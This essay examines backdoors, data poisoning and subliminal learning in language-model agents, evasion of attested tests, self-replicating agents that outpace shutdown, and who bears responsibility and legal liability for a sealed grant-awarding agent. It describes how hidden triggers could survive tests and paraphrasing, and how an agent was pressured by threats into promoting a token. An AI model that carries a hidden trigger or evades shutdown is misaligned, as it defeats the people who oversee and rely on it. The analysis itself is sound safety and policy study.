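An honest developer may still launch an agent with a backdoor, because other people can plant one through the model's training data, much of which comes from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack required no more poisoned documents, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest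 models' training text.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than favouring an applicant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The attack is therefore unproven against a finished commercial model, but a developer can't rule it out by pointing to the size of the training set.

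Reading the data may not reveal the influence either. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote on an unrelated subject. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used it to pass on a backdoor:

1. They trained a "teacher" model to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, which produced about 90,000 examples without any names or French.
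3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on those lists.
4. They asked the student ordinary questions with and without names.

The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. Their teachers did so for 95.5% of these prompts. The students never answered in French to prompts with men's names or no name. These three students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next number. A student that learned only from the numbers themselves needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of answering in French peaked at 17.0%.

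How far this extends to ordinary training is in dispute. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. In their experiments on animal preferences, the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. *Beyond Owls* appeared later but also used LoRA for its students, so it doesn't answer this objection.

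*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new kinds of training data it tried, and describes a method for identifying and preventing it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference can pass even through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Training on paraphrases written by a model that preferred dolphins raised the trained model's preference for them by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about another subject, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Filtering by content wouldn't have prevented this, so the paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly.

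Subliminal learning seems to need a teacher and student with the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a letter-counting ability to a model from a different family, the student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. A developer who wanted to exploit it would therefore train a teacher from the same base model as the grant agent. The training data could be public and consist entirely of numbers, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it.

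### What the partial remedies change

Publishing an agent's instructions lets readers see one kind of influence the developer has on it. If the agent runs in an enclave, the measurement, or a hash in the user report data, can also show that it runs on the published text. When a company only posts its prompts online, readers have to trust that the agent uses them.

Attestation can also cover tests of the model. Jin and colleagues mention several systems that use enclaves to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores. A program inside the enclave runs a test on the model's weights and puts the score in a signed record with a hash of those weights. The applicant compares that hash with the one for the running agent. For the grant agent, the test might use 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's university, and measure how often the difference changes the award.

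Such a test could expose a constant preference for one university, and the developer couldn't make up the score. It would miss a backdoor unless one of its applications happened to contain the trigger. If one application in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including it. Whoever writes the test also gains influence, because a developer who knows what it covers can hide the preference in cases it leaves out.

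An attested record of training goes further back and could contain hashes of the starting weights, the data, the training code and the finished weights. An applicant could then rule out a secret extra round of training between the recorded starting weights and the finished ones. But in the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the company runs the right program on the right data and cheats only in its random numbers. They therefore say that the person checking must supply those numbers, the trainer must prove that they are genuine, or several servers, at least one of them honest, must generate them jointly. Even then, the record shows only that the model was trained with the recorded code and data. If the developer chose the data, the data may contain the preference, and with subliminal learning, a reader might not recognise it there.

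*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* also analyses a defence that adds random noise to each input, so that a small, carefully chosen detail is disrupted before it reaches the model. Nobody has to find the backdoor first. A rough equivalent for the grant agent would be to have another model paraphrase every application before the agent reads it. The defence works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger needs, and a developer who knows about it can choose a trigger that survives. For example, most paraphrases would leave a budget of exactly $9,870 unchanged.

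For many applicants, the most useful remedy is a widely studied open-weight model that the developer hasn't altered. The model's hash has to match that of the public release. The name isn't enough, because a few hours of extra training can entirely remove an open model's safeguards, according to research that Hu and colleagues cite. If the hashes match and the model was released before the grant was announced, the developer can't have trained it to prefer one of the applicants. The model's trainer still decided what it tends to value, and may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned documents, but is less likely than the developer to have a friend among the eight applicants.

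The developer still chooses which model to use. If there are twenty suitable models and the developer can guess roughly what the applications will say, the developer could try all twenty and launch the one that picks the friend. A choice among *k* models can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, and log₂ 20 is about 4.3, more than the 3 bits needed to single out one of eight applicants. With only two models, the limit is 1 bit. The applicant can reduce this influence by asking the developer to name the model and publish the instructions before anyone knows who will apply.

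## Deciding whether the developer is still the author of what the agent does

Suppose the grant agent passes every check and pays applicant 6. Applicant 2 complains, and the developer replies that the agent made the decision and nobody could have interfered. The evidence may well support the second claim, but whether the agent made the decision depends on what makes someone the author of an act. A developer can stop being the author in one sense and still be the author in others.

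### Four senses of "author"

A person may count as the author of an agent's act because they

- caused the agent to exist,
- wrote its dispositions, meaning its settled tendencies to respond in certain ways,
- had the reasons that the act expresses, or
- could have stopped it.

If someone writes a few lines of code to send a friend a birthday message, all four descriptions fit that person. With the grant agent, no single party fits all four. The developer launched it and wrote its instructions, but the company that trained the model formed most of its other dispositions.

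The reasons for the award are harder to attribute. Suppose the agent writes that applicant 6 had the most realistic budget. If a realistic budget is one of the published criteria, the award reflects a reason the developer holds, even though the developer never saw this budget. If the developer secretly trained the agent to prefer applicant 6, the award reflects the developer's wish to help a friend, whatever the agent writes about budgets.

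A proof of non-interference is relevant only to whether the developer could have stopped the agent's act, and it doesn't fully settle even that. The developers of tee_hee_he couldn't rewrite a post, but they could have prevented the next one by switching off the machine. They could also have prevented everything the agent did by not launching it.

Agents that create other agents complicate the first sense. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Spore.fun, where agents spawn new agents and even the person who deployed the first agents can't single-handedly control them or shut them down. That person causes a third-generation agent to exist only indirectly, but still wrote its instructions if the original ones were passed down unchanged.

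### Adulthood, wills and shared work

tee_hee_he's makers hold that handing over the keys makes the acts the agent's own. Nous Research compares an ordinary AI account to "a kid on training wheels" whose parent can make it do things, and which hasn't yet reached adulthood. The post calls the agent's memory, model and program loop its "body" and its accounts its "property", and defines true property as what one can independently defend. Some of this is a joke (the post also calls the agent a pet rock), but there is a serious argument behind it.

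Parents cause a child to exist and shape her temperament, beliefs and habits, yet nobody calls either parent the author of what she does at forty. So causing and shaping someone can't be enough for permanent authorship of her actions. On this view, her parents' authorship ended when they lost the power to direct her. A developer who has lost the power to direct an agent should also stop being the author of what it does, and can prove that loss better than any parent could.

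But much else changes between the ages of four and forty. An adult can weigh reasons, learn from mistakes and reject what her parents taught her. Giving a four-year-old her own bank account and a lock on her bedroom door wouldn't make her an adult. Similarly, exclusive control of an X account gives an agent a kind of independence, but not the capacities that make an adult's acts her own.

The opposite view is that the developer remains the author, because losing the power to revise a text doesn't end a person's authorship of it. A will, for example, takes effect after its writer has died and can no longer change it, but the writer is still its author. Attestation may even strengthen the developer's claim to authorship, because a matching hash shows that the running program is the one the developer released.

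The comparison to a letter fits the bot with thirty prewritten messages perfectly, but it fits the grant agent less well, because a letter's words are already written. A closer comparison is a will that leaves $10,000 to a trustee, who must give it to whichever of eight relatives most deserves it. The trustee is the author of that choice, even though the dead person is the author of the arrangement. But a trustee has her own reasons and can refuse the job. Someone who defends the will comparison can say that the agent has no reasons of its own and can't refuse, so the author of its choice is the person who set it up.

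A third view is that authorship is a matter of degree. A film is the work of its writer, director, actors and editor, and an agent's act may likewise owe something to the developer, the model's trainer and everyone who has written to the agent. This explains why the thirty-message bot seems more like its developer's work than the grant agent does, even if both have equally good attestations. But if the shares are vague, a developer could take credit for an agent's witty posts and blame the agent for its cruel ones, so the shares need to rest on facts that an outsider can check.

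### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can be responsible for acts that someone else designed them to perform. The debate concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they can't.

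Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary because she wants a certain event to occur thirty years later. From the laws of nature and the state of the universe, she works out that the zygote will become Ernie, who will deliberate rationally, judge a certain act to be best, and perform it, which brings the event about. Ernie grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled, and nobody coerces him. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story:

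1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't a free agent and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal one does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele himself doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

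Fischer rejects that premise as unsupported. He starts with John and Mary, whose contraception fails and who decide to keep the baby. Thirty years later, their son Ernie does something for which he seems responsible. Fischer then varies the parents' intentions in steps: they wanted a child, they had detailed wishes about the child, they believed that conceiving at that moment would lead to a particular act, and finally they conceived in order to bring about that act. He can't see how any of this would affect Ernie's responsibility, which he thinks has a more "local" basis, and he thinks replacing the parents with Diana shouldn't affect it either. Readers who start with Diana tend to reach the opposite verdict, and the argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other, so Fischer calls the result a stalemate.

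In the theory that Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza, the local basis for acting freely is that the act comes from a mechanism that responds suitably to reasons and is the person's own. Their *Responsibility and Control* (1998) makes ownership depend on the person's history. The mechanism becomes hers as she comes to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame.

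Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, in its standard form in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), reaches ordinary life in steps. As a summary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains, a man called Professor Plum decides in each case to kill someone named White for his own advantage. The cases differ in what determines his decision:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly, from moment to moment.
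2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly and can't control him afterwards.
3. Strict training at home and in his community, when he was too young to resist, made him reason selfishly.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no case differs from the next in a relevant way, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either. As Demetriou summarises the diagnosis in *The Soft-line Solution*, Plum lacks enough control because his manipulators causally determine what he thinks and does. If being causally determined excuses Plum, it also excuses everyone in a deterministic world.

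In Michael McKenna's "hard-line" reply (2008), a compatibilist starts with the fourth case, where Plum seems responsible, and carries that verdict back to the first. A compatibilist giving a "soft-line" reply instead looks for a difference between the cases. According to *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015), Demetriou's reply led Pereboom to weaken his argument considerably in 2014, though Matheson thinks he didn't need to.

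### What carries over to an agent

In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists control a man named Plum directly, much as an operator could control an agent by rewriting its transcript between steps. In his second case, they program Plum at the start, like a developer who builds everything in before launch and then loses access. A proof of non-interference can show that an agent's situation resembles the second case rather than the first. Pereboom and McKenna disagree about whether Plum is responsible, but both deny that the difference between these cases affects the answer. That counts against the claim that an agent becomes the author of its acts when the developer gives up access.

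The arguments help much less in deciding whether the agent can take over authorship from the developer. Mele, Fischer and Pereboom all describe people who deliberate rationally and could be responsible if nothing in their origins prevented it. Fischer can call Ernie responsible because he has stipulated that Ernie meets every plausible compatibilist condition, but nobody can stipulate that about the grant agent.

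Part of Fischer and Ravizza's condition can be tested by changing the eight applications so that a different applicant is clearly the best, then checking whether the award changes. The thirty-message bot would fail any such test, and so would an agent with a strong trained-in preference. Ownership is harder to show, since an agent may write that it accepts blame for its decisions only because the developer added a line to its instructions.

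The arguments also address a different question from the applicant's. Fischer concludes that Diana's intentions don't matter to Ernie's responsibility. Her intentions still matter a great deal to her own responsibility. If she designed him to bring about a disaster, the disaster is her doing whether or not it is also his. Two people can each be the author of one act, and possibly neither the developer nor the agent has a strong claim to a particular act. The adulthood and will comparisons make both possibilities easy to miss, because they suggest that authorship must belong to either the developer or the agent.

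Diana also has perfect foresight, which no developer has. Schlosser points out in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that Ernie will meet countless situations in thirty years, and that a zygote has few properties compared with those he will acquire. Diana therefore has to place the zygote in circumstances that fit its nature at every later step. Schlosser calls this indirect manipulation and argues that it distinguishes Ernie from normal people, which would make Mele's second premise false.

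Most current agents start with a model's billions of parameters and later add only a transcript and some notes. A developer can't plan an agent's every act the way Diana plans Ernie's, but the starting design may account for much more of what the agent does than a zygote does of an adult's life.

Randomness in the model's word choices doesn't make the agent more of an author. If the award depends partly on chance, the developer determined it less closely, but a random draw isn't the agent's reason for anything. A similar point applies to people. Demetriou, publishing as Mickelson, argues that Ernie lacks free will because of luck in his starting make-up, not because of deterministic laws. On this view, Ernie hasn't created himself in the way freedom requires. An agent that didn't choose its model or its instructions is subject to at least as much luck of this kind.

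### A test with three questions

The view that authorship comes in degrees survives these arguments best, provided that someone can say what the degrees depend on. For any particular act, an outsider can ask three things:

- How specifically did the design fix the act?
- Could the developer have foreseen it at launch?
- How much of what led to it did the agent acquire afterwards, and from whom?

The specificity of a design matters because the more details the developer fixes, the less is left for anything else to decide. When there are eight applicants and the design names the winner, the applications contribute 0 bits to the choice. They contribute about 3 bits, enough to single out one of the eight, if the design only sets fair criteria that are published before anyone applies.

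Whether a developer could foresee an agent's behavior depends on how specifically we describe that behavior. The developer of an agent that insults people may not foresee any particular insult, but can foresee that the agent will insult people. It makes sense to judge foreseeability at launch, or at the last moment when the developer could still change something. If the developer discovered a surprising behavior during testing and left it in place, that behavior was foreseeable by then.

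Schlosser's distinction between three kinds of circumstances helps with the third question. Formative circumstances, such as those of childhood, shape a person in ways he clearly isn't responsible for. Transformative circumstances change him in ways he is partly responsible for. Eliciting circumstances only bring out a character he already has. A rude message that provokes a rude reply from an agent is eliciting if the agent would have answered any such message that way on its first day. Notes that change how the agent treats people next year are closer to formative. Calling them transformative would require showing that the agent was partly responsible for the change.

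| | Scripted poster | Prompted character | Agent with long accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specifically the design fixed the act | Word for word | Voice, topics and limits, but seldom the sentence | Starting tendencies and the rules for what to remember |
| What the developer could foresee | Every post | The kind of post | That other people would shape it, but often not how |
| What the agent has acquired | Nothing | The current conversation and perhaps a few notes | Years of notes, many from people it has dealt with |
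| Likely authors | The developer | The developer and the model's trainer, with anyone who prompted the post | All of these, with a larger share for whoever supplied the memories |

A bot that posts from a script is like a letter scheduled for later delivery. Proving that its developer can't interfere shows only that the developer can't withdraw a message. An agent prompted to play a character is more like an actor improvising a detailed role. If the instructions ask for a bitter gambler who mocks his followers, the developer is the author of the mockery in general, even though the model words each insult.

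Long memory reduces the developer's share of authorship, but that share doesn't automatically pass to the agent. If applicants tell the grant agent for three years that rural projects fail, and it stops funding those projects, the applicants helped shape its new disposition. The developer may have been one of those applicants, under another name, so only memories from other sources count against the developer's authorship.

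Where someone can copy the whole agent, the test needn't rely on impressions. A tester can rerun the same decisions, replacing one part at a time. Suppose the grant agent seems to favour university teams, and the tester runs it 100 times on invented applications in each condition (all figures illustrative):

| Part replaced | Awards to university teams |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Accumulated memory, with the memory it had at launch | 57 |
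| Instructions, with a plain request to choose the best application | 52 |
| Model, with one from another company | 21 |

With 100 runs in each condition, differences of 3 and 8 awards could easily be chance, but a difference of 39 is about six standard errors. The preference therefore comes mainly from the model, and the trainer is its main author in the sense of having written the disposition. The trainer may not have intended this, or been able to foresee that anyone would use the model to award grants. The developer chose the model, and a developer who had run this test before launch would have known about the preference and accepted it.

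The test can show who contributed to a disposition, but the contributions needn't add up to 100%. For example, an instruction to favour "established institutions" might affect only one model. Replacing either the instruction or the model would then remove the whole preference, so the developer and the trainer would each seem to account for all of it.

### Truth Terminal and Andy Ayrey

Truth Terminal, the AI account whose posts moved the price of several cryptocurrencies, shows that many people can contribute to a single character. Andy Ayrey, a designer and researcher from New Zealand, created it in 2024. He had earlier set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude to talk to each other automatically. According to Pirate Wires, in one of about 9,000 conversations they invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene image from the early web.

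Ayrey then tried to copy himself by training an open model on his conversations with Claude. He hoped for something curious and reflective, but a coding error gave too much weight to exchanges in which he had said something that made Claude refuse. The result was a crude, attention-seeking version of his teenage self, with a fondness for the mock religion. According to CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the open model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the training text was just 500 megabytes.

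Ayrey therefore wrote much of the character without intending to. Meta trained Llama, and Anthropic trained the Claude models whose answers made up the other half of his conversations, so both companies have some claim to have helped write the character's dispositions. By the test, that claim is weak for any particular post, because neither company could have foreseen that a designer would combine its model with this material and a coding error. Ayrey couldn't foresee the personality when he started the training either, but Pirate Wires reports that he ran the model and saw what it was like before giving it an X account. From then on, he could foresee the kind of post it would produce.

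Ayrey told CIP, "I select branches", meaning that he chose among the model's possible continuations and led it towards novel ones. A photographer who publishes one frame out of two hundred is an author of that picture even if the camera took all of them automatically. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, reported that Ayrey held the account's login details but said he didn't post from it, that he had deleted two posts, and that he monitored it in real time to reinforce its learning. Pirate Wires adds that he didn't let it post some material and later built a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters. Protos reports that he modified its code and could have shut it down at any time.

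All four senses of authorship therefore apply to Ayrey to some extent, which is a further reason to doubt Hu and colleagues' description of Truth Terminal as self-sovereign. Ettinger found it unclear whether the agent interacted with its cryptocurrency wallet at all. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger said that someone had "coached" the AI into its posts and that unrelated people had then turned them into memes. This account understates the model's contribution, since the model produced text that Ayrey hadn't written and sometimes hadn't expected, but it correctly counts the audience among the contributors. According to Protos, people other than Ayrey launched GOAT, the token that made the account famous, and Truth Terminal endorsed it.

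Ayrey told CIP he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas that people spread, or the bot that posts. He compared his relationship with it to raising a child and said that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". Pirate Wires reports that he set up a foundation through which the AI can enter contracts with the help of human custodians, and that he hoped it would choose to sit on his board once it grew out of its teenage phase. Unlike tee_hee_he's makers, he links growing up to how the model behaves rather than to who holds its passwords.

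One post by Truth Terminal shows how authorship can shift to a stranger. According to Pirate Wires, the agent once promoted a token because another account had threatened to throw the agent in a bathtub with a microwave. The agent's design did not determine that post, and Ayrey could hardly have foreseen the specific threat, though he could have foreseen that promoters would press the account for endorsements. The threat was an eliciting circumstance, since it worked on a tendency the model already had. The post is best read as expressing the reasons of the person who wanted the token promoted.

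If Ayrey had locked Truth Terminal in an enclave on the day he opened its account, he would have lost the power to choose branches, delete posts, reinforce its learning and add the filter. He would still have supplied the training text and launched a character whose habits he knew. The stranger's threat would have worked just as well. Later promoters would have found the account easier to use without a filter, and they would have gained much of the influence Ayrey gave up.

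## Deciding who answers for harm when nobody can correct the agent

Andy Ayrey could at least delete a Truth Terminal post that hurt someone. Suppose the sealed grant agent publishes its reasons for each rejection and falsely says that applicant 4 forged a reference. An employer reads this and withdraws a job offer. Applicant 4 asks the developer to remove the statement and pay for the loss. The developer replies with the attestation and says that nobody can steer the agent, so only the agent is to blame.

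If the proof holds, the developer can't remove the sentence now and didn't dictate it through a private command. That would refute an accusation that the developer deliberately used the agent to smear applicant 4.

The same proof may also help applicant 4. The developer wrote a program with no way to withdraw a false statement, removed their own access, and published evidence of having done so. They can't help now because of a choice they made, and the published code may be the best evidence of that choice.

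The proof doesn't identify the developer. A quote identifies a processor and a program, but the person who launched the program may be anonymous. Applicant 4 would have to look for a name in the cloud company's customer records or trace the payment that funded the wallet.

Knowing who is morally responsible for the harm doesn't settle the dispute either, because the law often makes people pay for harm they neither wanted nor caused. For example, an employer usually pays when a delivery driver causes an accident on the job.

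### Nobody to name, or nobody able to act

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two ways the usual remedies can fail. In an accountability gap, there is no identifiable person or organisation to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, there is one, but nothing done to them changes or stops the running system.

Either gap can occur without the other. If applicant 4 can't find out who launched the agent but the cloud company can switch it off, there is only an accountability gap. If the developer launched it under their own name but copies now run on machines they can't reach, there is only an incapacitation gap.

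Hu and Rong argue that either gap defeats every rule that works by telling someone what to do, be it a licence, an audit, a fine or a court order. Such rules depend on having someone to address, outsiders who can detect a breach, an authority with jurisdiction, and a system that will change if the person complies.

The argument works well for an order to correct the agent but badly for compensation, because a developer who can't delete the statement about applicant 4 can still pay for the lost job. Hu and Rong also say that deterrence fails, because code keeps running after its maker goes to prison. But punishment can still deter other people from launching new agents, even if the old one is still running.

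A proof of non-interference is also not enough to establish an incapacitation gap. Such a proof normally makes an exception for the host's off switch, so someone can still stop the agent even if nobody can correct it. A developer who rents the machine, learns about the false statement and keeps paying the bill has made a new decision after launch.

An off switch matters less if an agent can move to other servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible agent that earns money, rents its own servers and copies itself. It would survive if it started new copies faster than people shut them down. For example, if it started three copies a week and people shut down two, the number of copies would grow by one a week whatever the developer did. Spore.fun's agents, which spawn new ones, already have some of these features, but Qu and colleagues consider such systems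 limited because most depend on issuing tokens for income. They say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

### Responsibility spread across layers

In *Sovereign Agents* (February 2026), Hu and Rong explain how everyone involved in running an agent can have a reason to disclaim responsibility. They describe responsibility as spread across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern the protocols, and "economic participants". The cable company carries encrypted traffic it can't read. The computers that run a blockchain have to process every valid transaction. A person who rents out a machine can't see inside the enclave, which the chip's manufacturer designed to keep everyone out. The agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, adds token holders to this list, who own a cryptocurrency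 tied to the agent.

These excuses are reasonable for a cable company, which serves everyone on the same terms and has no say in what an agent does. They don't apply to the person who launched the agent, whom this account describes mainly as someone who may have lost control. Hu and Rong ask how anyone can be accountable for behaviour they can't observe. The grant agent's developer can't observe its behaviour because they decided not to. The paper allows for this reply when it mentions "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for an agent's later actions without controlling it from day to day.

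### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since January 2026, California has barred the simplest version of the developer's defence, which is that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not make that argument in a lawsuit over harm the AI allegedly caused (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

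The rule removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Applicant 4 would still have to prove every element of an ordinary claim. The defendant may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people.

A proof of non-interference could be useful evidence on those points. The developer might use it to show that the false accusation came from instructions that a rival applicant had planted in the agent's memory. The law allows the developer to blame another person in this way, but not to argue that since nobody could interfere, the agent did it. The claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would write falls between these two arguments. The statute allows evidence on foreseeability, but a developer could use it to make the forbidden argument in different words, and courts will have to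 decide how much of this to allow.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that legislators worried because AI systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foresight and blame. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

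California's general rule on negligence makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. In the case of the grant agent, a court could ask whether a careful person would have launched an agent that let a language model publish accusations about named people with no way to retract them.

### The manufacturer's control in EU law

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover tee_hee_he, which launched in 2024. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class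 Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was still at an early stage.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that Article 11(2) removes this defence when the cause of the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is either software or a lack of necessary safety updates. Under Article 4, control includes being able to supply updates.

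A developer who can prove that they are unable to update an agent could be less liable for some of the harm it causes. If the agent became dangerous a year after launch because nobody patched it, the developer can argue that patching it was outside their control.

It wouldn't help with a defect that existed at launch. If the grant agent's model already tended to invent accusations, it makes no difference that the developer couldn't fix it later. The directive's introductory recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists the ability to keep learning among the factors a court considers when deciding whether a product was defective. An injured person could even argue that an agent nobody can repair was defective from the day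 it launched.

The directive also closes part of the accountability gap. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against an importer or an authorised representative. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month. A company that sells other people's agents therefore has a reason to find out who made them. These rules don't help if an anonymous developer launches an agent without going through a seller.

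Applicant 4 would probably get nothing for the lost job. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based lawsuits over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left. Later in October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

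### Promises made by electronic agents

Older US rules apply to contract disputes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated system that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, such agents can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also upholds contracts that electronic agents make, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

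Suppose the developer's published rules promise $10,000 to the applicant the agent selects, and the agent announces that it has selected applicant 6 but never pays. If the rules amount to a contract, the developer can't escape it by pointing out that nobody reviewed the announcement, because the Act covers that situation.

The attestation may even help applicant 6, because section 9 allows evidence of a security procedure to show whose act an electronic record was. The attestation quote can show that the announcement came from the program the developer released, but applicant 6 would still need other evidence to connect that program to a named person.

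The Act doesn't address a program that its user can no longer direct. In 1999, an electronic agent was typically a program like an ordering system, which its owner could turn off. The developer of a sealed agent could argue that the agent stopped being their tool when they gave up access. But the Act's definition already covers programs that act independently, and the developer launched the grant agent to award money under their own rules.

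### Tornado Cash

The closest decided cases concern Tornado Cash, a program without any AI. It is a group of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the ability to change the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

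Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute behind the sanctions allows the government to block "property" in which foreigners have an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

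The ruling held that one statute didn't cover the contracts. It didn't decide whether the people who wrote and released them had to answer for the consequences, and courts have treated those people differently. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. It reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it to, so they were responsible for its operation. Pertsev appealed.

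In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another co-founder, of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, arguing that no rational jury could have found every element of the offence proven. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, heard arguments in April 2026 but didn't rule, leaving both the conviction and the retrial unsettled.

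Storm's lawyers say that he only wrote open-source code and didn't control what others did with it. Prosecutors rely heavily on what he did after the code was public. They say he kept working on the service, profited from money launderers, and continued to operate it after the sanctions. The case is therefore an imperfect test of whether someone must answer for a program they released and then left alone. If a developer seals an agent and leaves it alone, prosecutors have much less evidence of conduct after its release, though they have some if the developer collects a share of the agent's earnings.

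Hu and Rong use Tornado Cash as their main example of an incapacitation gap, since the contracts kept running after Pertsev's conviction. But they also cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through it, because other companies complied. The law could therefore reduce use of the contracts even though it couldn't change their code. The grant agent's activity could similarly be limited if its email provider or the exchange that converts its cryptocurrency refused to deal with it.

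### Releasing something that nobody can recall

A proof of non-interference shows that the developer can't control the agent after launch. It doesn't settle a claim about the launch itself, which depends on what the developer knew and could have done beforehand. Similarly, if a driver parks a lorry on a hill and releases the handbrake, proof that the lorry couldn't be stopped once it was rolling wouldn't excuse the driver, because the complaint is about releasing the handbrake.

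Hu and Fangting compare agents without owners to feral animals. The law generally holds owners responsible for their domestic animals and nobody responsible for feral ones. An owner could then escape responsibility by releasing an animal, so many places also make abandonment a crime. Hu and Fangting imagine an equivalent for agents, a technical standard from 2035 that requires each one to have a human owner and a named heir. In their scenario, an agent gets around the standard by inventing a human and inheriting itself.

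A hypothetical example shows why a rule about abandonment matters. Suppose an agent causes $40,000 of harm a year if left alone, and a developer who keeps the power to correct it can reduce this to $10,000 by spending $5,000 on supervision. If lack of control is a complete defence, a developer who keeps control pays $15,000 a year for harm and supervision, while one who gives it up pays nothing. Developers would then save money by choosing the more harmful design. If they have to pay for harm that follows from the release, giving up control costs them $40,000 a year, so supervision is cheaper.

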